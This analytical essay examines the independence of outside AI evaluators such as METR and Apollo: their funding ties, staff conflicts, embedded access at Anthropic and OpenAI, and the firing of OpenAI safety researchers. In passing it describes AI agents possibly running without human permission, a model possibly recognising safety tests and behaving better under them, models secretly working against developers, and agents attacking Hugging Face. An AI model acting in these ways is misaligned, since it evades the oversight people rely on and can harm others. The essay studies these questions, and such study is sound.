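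People also move from funders to evaluators. Ajeya Cotra was a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy when Transformer quoted her on developers' safety policies in *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. The blogger thezvi now identifies her as a METR staff member in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Transformer article disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the publication's main funder, so journalists who cover this field can also share a donor with the people they quote.

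In August 2026 METR, which is funded by donations, announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But developers also give METR free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that ended this access would disrupt that other work as well as the next review of its own models.

Like research based on directors' biographies, Bak-Coleman's map shows that two organizations have someone in common, but not how close the people involved are or whether the connection changed a review. A former OpenAI employee may be loyal to the company or may have left because of a quarrel with it. Bak-Coleman also used AI extensively to build the map and asks readers to report mistakes.

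Bak-Coleman expects these replies and says his point is about structure and public trust, not anyone's intentions. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators took money from a charity backed by oil investors. His argument is fairly persuasive about independence in appearance but less so about independence in fact. He also disagrees with many evaluators about something unrelated to their ties, since he dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims".

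### What reviewers disclosed in 2026

The first four ties in the table come from Bak-Coleman's follow-up post, and the last from METR's own account of its work.

| Tie | Work it affects | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed | METR's disclosures for that assessment |
| Tom Cunningham had recently left OpenAI for METR | METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | His own website, but not the report's AEF-1 checklist |
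| Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o | Transluce's mental-health report, which evaluated GPT-4o | His own website and OpenAI's document |
| Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 | Goodfire's assessment of OpenAI | Goodfire's funding announcement |
| METR needs good working relationships with developers | METR's Frontier Risk Report | The report itself |

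The job talks are the most serious of the individual ties, because the evaluator stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill while judging the company. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks. He does not say whether METR also limited the person's role or had a colleague check the work, steps the auditors' code suggests.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which he quotes in his first post, sets a sensible test. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether an outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The answer is probably yes if the evaluator helped decide what ambiguous evidence meant, and probably no if they only collected test scores that a colleague could check.

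Readers could not check those decisions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR accepted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. An undisclosed tie would have done more damage here than in a report whose evidence was all public.

Cunningham's case is milder. The Frontier Risk Report credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure, and someone who has worked at OpenAI may notice things that other evaluators miss. METR could accurately answer the checklist's question about simultaneous employment without mentioning him, but it could easily have added a sentence about his old job.

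Anthropic, a rival of the company under review, has invested in Goodfire, the reviewer. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the shares.

### Keeping companies willing to take part

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the effect of a working relationship. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how the companies use and monitor those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

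The companies could not veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR made several concessions to keep them involved:

- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
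- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to these removals.
- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It says its need for strong working relationships affected the project's design and smaller decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

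Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary good practice, but the people who decide which claims are weak or marginal also want to stay on good terms with the company, and they would find it hard to notice if their standard were slightly generous. A company's right to leave quietly is a bigger problem. If one had pulled out after seeing bad results, the report would have covered only the remaining companies, and readers would not have known from it that another had taken part.

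None of this requires friendship between METR's staff and the companies' staff. An organization can also have its own interest in keeping a relationship, and recusing one employee would not remove that interest.

### How much a critical review proves

METR has also criticized the companies it depends on. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might have recognized Anthropic's safety tests as tests and behaved better because of it.

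A second review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and lack of detail. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Finally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

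METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It published one review of the original report and another covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to use the first. This prevents a company from correcting its report and leaving the impression that the reviewer had found little wrong.

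A critical review is evidence that the reviewer is independent, but its strength depends on how often a sympathetic reviewer would write the same thing. Suppose an independent reviewer would publish a review this critical 60% of the time and a sympathetic reviewer 30% of the time. Someone who initially thought METR was equally likely to be either should then put the chance that it is independent at about 67%. A second critical review would raise this to 80% if it were separate evidence, but two reviews of the same company by the same organization are not entirely separate.

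These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a sympathetic reviewer to be critical sometimes. A reviewer who never found fault would soon be useless to the developer, because nobody would believe the praise. METR's May review also left Anthropic's main conclusion standing. Its criticism of Anthropic's survey as poor was a fairly easy disagreement, like the director's vote on board structure in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, because it would be harder to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use.

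Still, the review shouldn't be dismissed. Its criticisms are specific, and METR put them in the summary. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic could have left out the miscounted answer without anyone noticing.

The November assessment was a harder test of METR's independence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. According to NDTV, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which is one of the two conditions that make a full outside review compulsory under its policy.

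But Anthropic may not have minded the finding. In a September essay, Dario Amodei had argued that AI was helping to build its successors and that the industry should slow down, and he had recommended METR as a suitable evaluator. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said that METR had "complete independence" and defended the removals, arguing that details of what was driving the acceleration could help competitors go faster too.

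The best evidence of METR's independence would be a METR finding which Anthropic's leaders both disliked and did not believe. Among METR's 2026 reviews, the criticism of the August report comes closest.

### The case for working inside a developer

Visitors learn less than residents. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones has a conflict of its own, which it discloses: its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

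Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers' intentions, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access than the ability to send a model questions, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave more safely. It also argues that deeper access could let a third party examine sensitive details of how a developer trained a model and publish only its conclusion.

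Apollo admits that a developer's own staff will always understand their training methods better than an outsider, but argues that detecting a deceptive model takes different skills, which one outside organization could build up and use at several developers. This works only if such reviews become normal across the industry rather than depending on a single cooperative company. Industry-wide reviews would also help independence, because a reviewer that assesses several developers depends less on keeping any one of them. But if one organization reviews every developer, its blind spots will affect them all.

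The September 2026 open letter set out what embedded evaluators should have. Besides its conditions on ownership and payment, it calls for:

- access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff
- direct contact with the company's board
- publication of findings and evidence, with only narrow and temporary removals
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

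An evaluator with secure funding can lose a developer's friendship without losing a salary.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets much of this. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question anything Anthropic removes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

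That instruction improves METR's access but makes it harder for METR to keep its distance. People who share an office, do similar work and talk as colleagues often become friends, and the researchers may have had much in common before they arrived.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from conversation. An engineer may mention over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, which the evaluator would not have learned from any document. A dispute at OpenAI showed that such contact can be risky for employees.

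OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave him no details and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned the company about losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

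Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she replied that she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke her access.

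OpenAI rejects this account. It said that all three had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also praised the three researchers' contributions and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. METR declined to comment.

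The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Both accounts could be partly true if an employee who was supposed to talk to METR passed on something the company had not approved.

Whatever led to the firings, colleagues who saw them have a reason to tell evaluators less. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess. Clear rules would also help evaluators. Staff who are unsure what they may say will probably confide only in people they already trust, so the evaluators with the most friends at the company will learn the most. Written permission to speak would let evaluators without friends there ask the same questions.

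### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR is examining alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Apollo is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's role sounds the most like a consultant's, since it is studying the internal workings of models during training mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

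Critics said OpenAI's agreements with assessors fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised them in September. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

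OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Under its terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi considers all four organizations credible choices.

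The rule on confirmation has some merit, because an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge. A tip can still tell Apollo where to look. The approved list is harder to defend as a safeguard against familiarity, because it concentrates an assessor's contact on a few people whom the company has picked. An assessor who spends four months talking to the same six engineers will get to know them well and may never meet a colleague who disagrees with them.

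### Length of stay and later jobs

Apollo has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. That is much shorter than the US nuclear regulator's normal limit of seven years for an inspector at one plant. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so an assessor who wants to join the next one has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Reports of METR's arrangement at Anthropic give no end date.

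None of the reported terms at either company requires evaluators to rotate or restricts the jobs they may take afterwards. The open letter's list of conditions, which it describes as incomplete, does not cover these subjects either. Nothing in the published terms would stop a member of METR's team from starting work at Anthropic days after reviewing it, whereas senior US bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they have examined.

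A one-year wait would make evaluation a less attractive career, which matters because the field is short of people. It would be easier to accept if it covered only the developer the person had reviewed. A ban on job talks during the review would be even less of a burden, because anyone who wanted to start such talks would first leave the team, and the organization would lose only one person from one project.

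### What each safeguard costs in expertise

The main safeguards differ in how many experts they use up and in which ties they deal with.

| Safeguard | Ties it deals with | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A known tie of one person | That person's knowledge, on the affected subject |
| Several reviewers | Ties that the reviewers do not share | More specialists for each developer |
| Rotation | Familiarity that grows over time | The months a newcomer spends learning the systems |
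| Selection by someone other than the developer | Gratitude to the developer and hope of reappointment | Very little, because everyone remains eligible |

Recusal disrupts a team little when it is narrow. A member of a six-person team who steps aside only from judging a friend's work can still contribute most of what they know, whereas stepping aside from everything would deprive the team of a sixth of its labour and perhaps its only expert on some subject. Even narrow recusals will be difficult for small evaluators, because an organization with five employees has fewer options for covering the work than one with 50.

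Under rotation, evaluators who stay longer spend a smaller share of their time learning a developer's systems. If learning them takes a month, that is a quarter of a four-month stay but only a twelfth of a year. Replacing two members of a six-person team every four months would give each member a year and always leave four people who already know the systems. Rotation would do little about friendships that began before the evaluators arrived, which may be most of them in this field.

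Using several reviewers takes more resources than any other option. Giving each of four developers two separate teams of six would take 48 qualified people. The benefit depends on how different the teams are. If each has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they have the same friends, funders and assumptions, the figure could stay close to 20%. OpenAI has four assessors, but they work mostly on different questions, so they may not check each other's conclusions. At Anthropic, METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access.

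A second reviewer would therefore add more if they came from outside the usual circle. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists methodological independence and fresh perspectives among the benefits outsiders can offer. A statistician who has never worked on AI could have spotted most of the faults that METR found in Anthropic's survey.

Having someone other than the developer choose the reviewers barely reduces the supply of experts, because the same people can still do the work. CNA reports that experts see developers' choice of their own reviewers as a threat to independence. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this concern by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. OpenAI's power to approve individual assessors adds to the concern, because a company could use it to keep out someone with a reputation for being difficult.

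Developers have a legitimate reason to vet people who will see their secrets. They could raise security objections with whoever chooses the reviewers, such as a regulator or a body like the Trust, which would then decide. Outside selection would reduce executives' candour more than reviewers' expertise. Adams and Ferreira's model of boards suggests that executives tell less to overseers they did not want, so these reviewers would need a firm right to documents and interviews. Whoever chooses them may also have friends among the candidates, and would have to declare those friendships.
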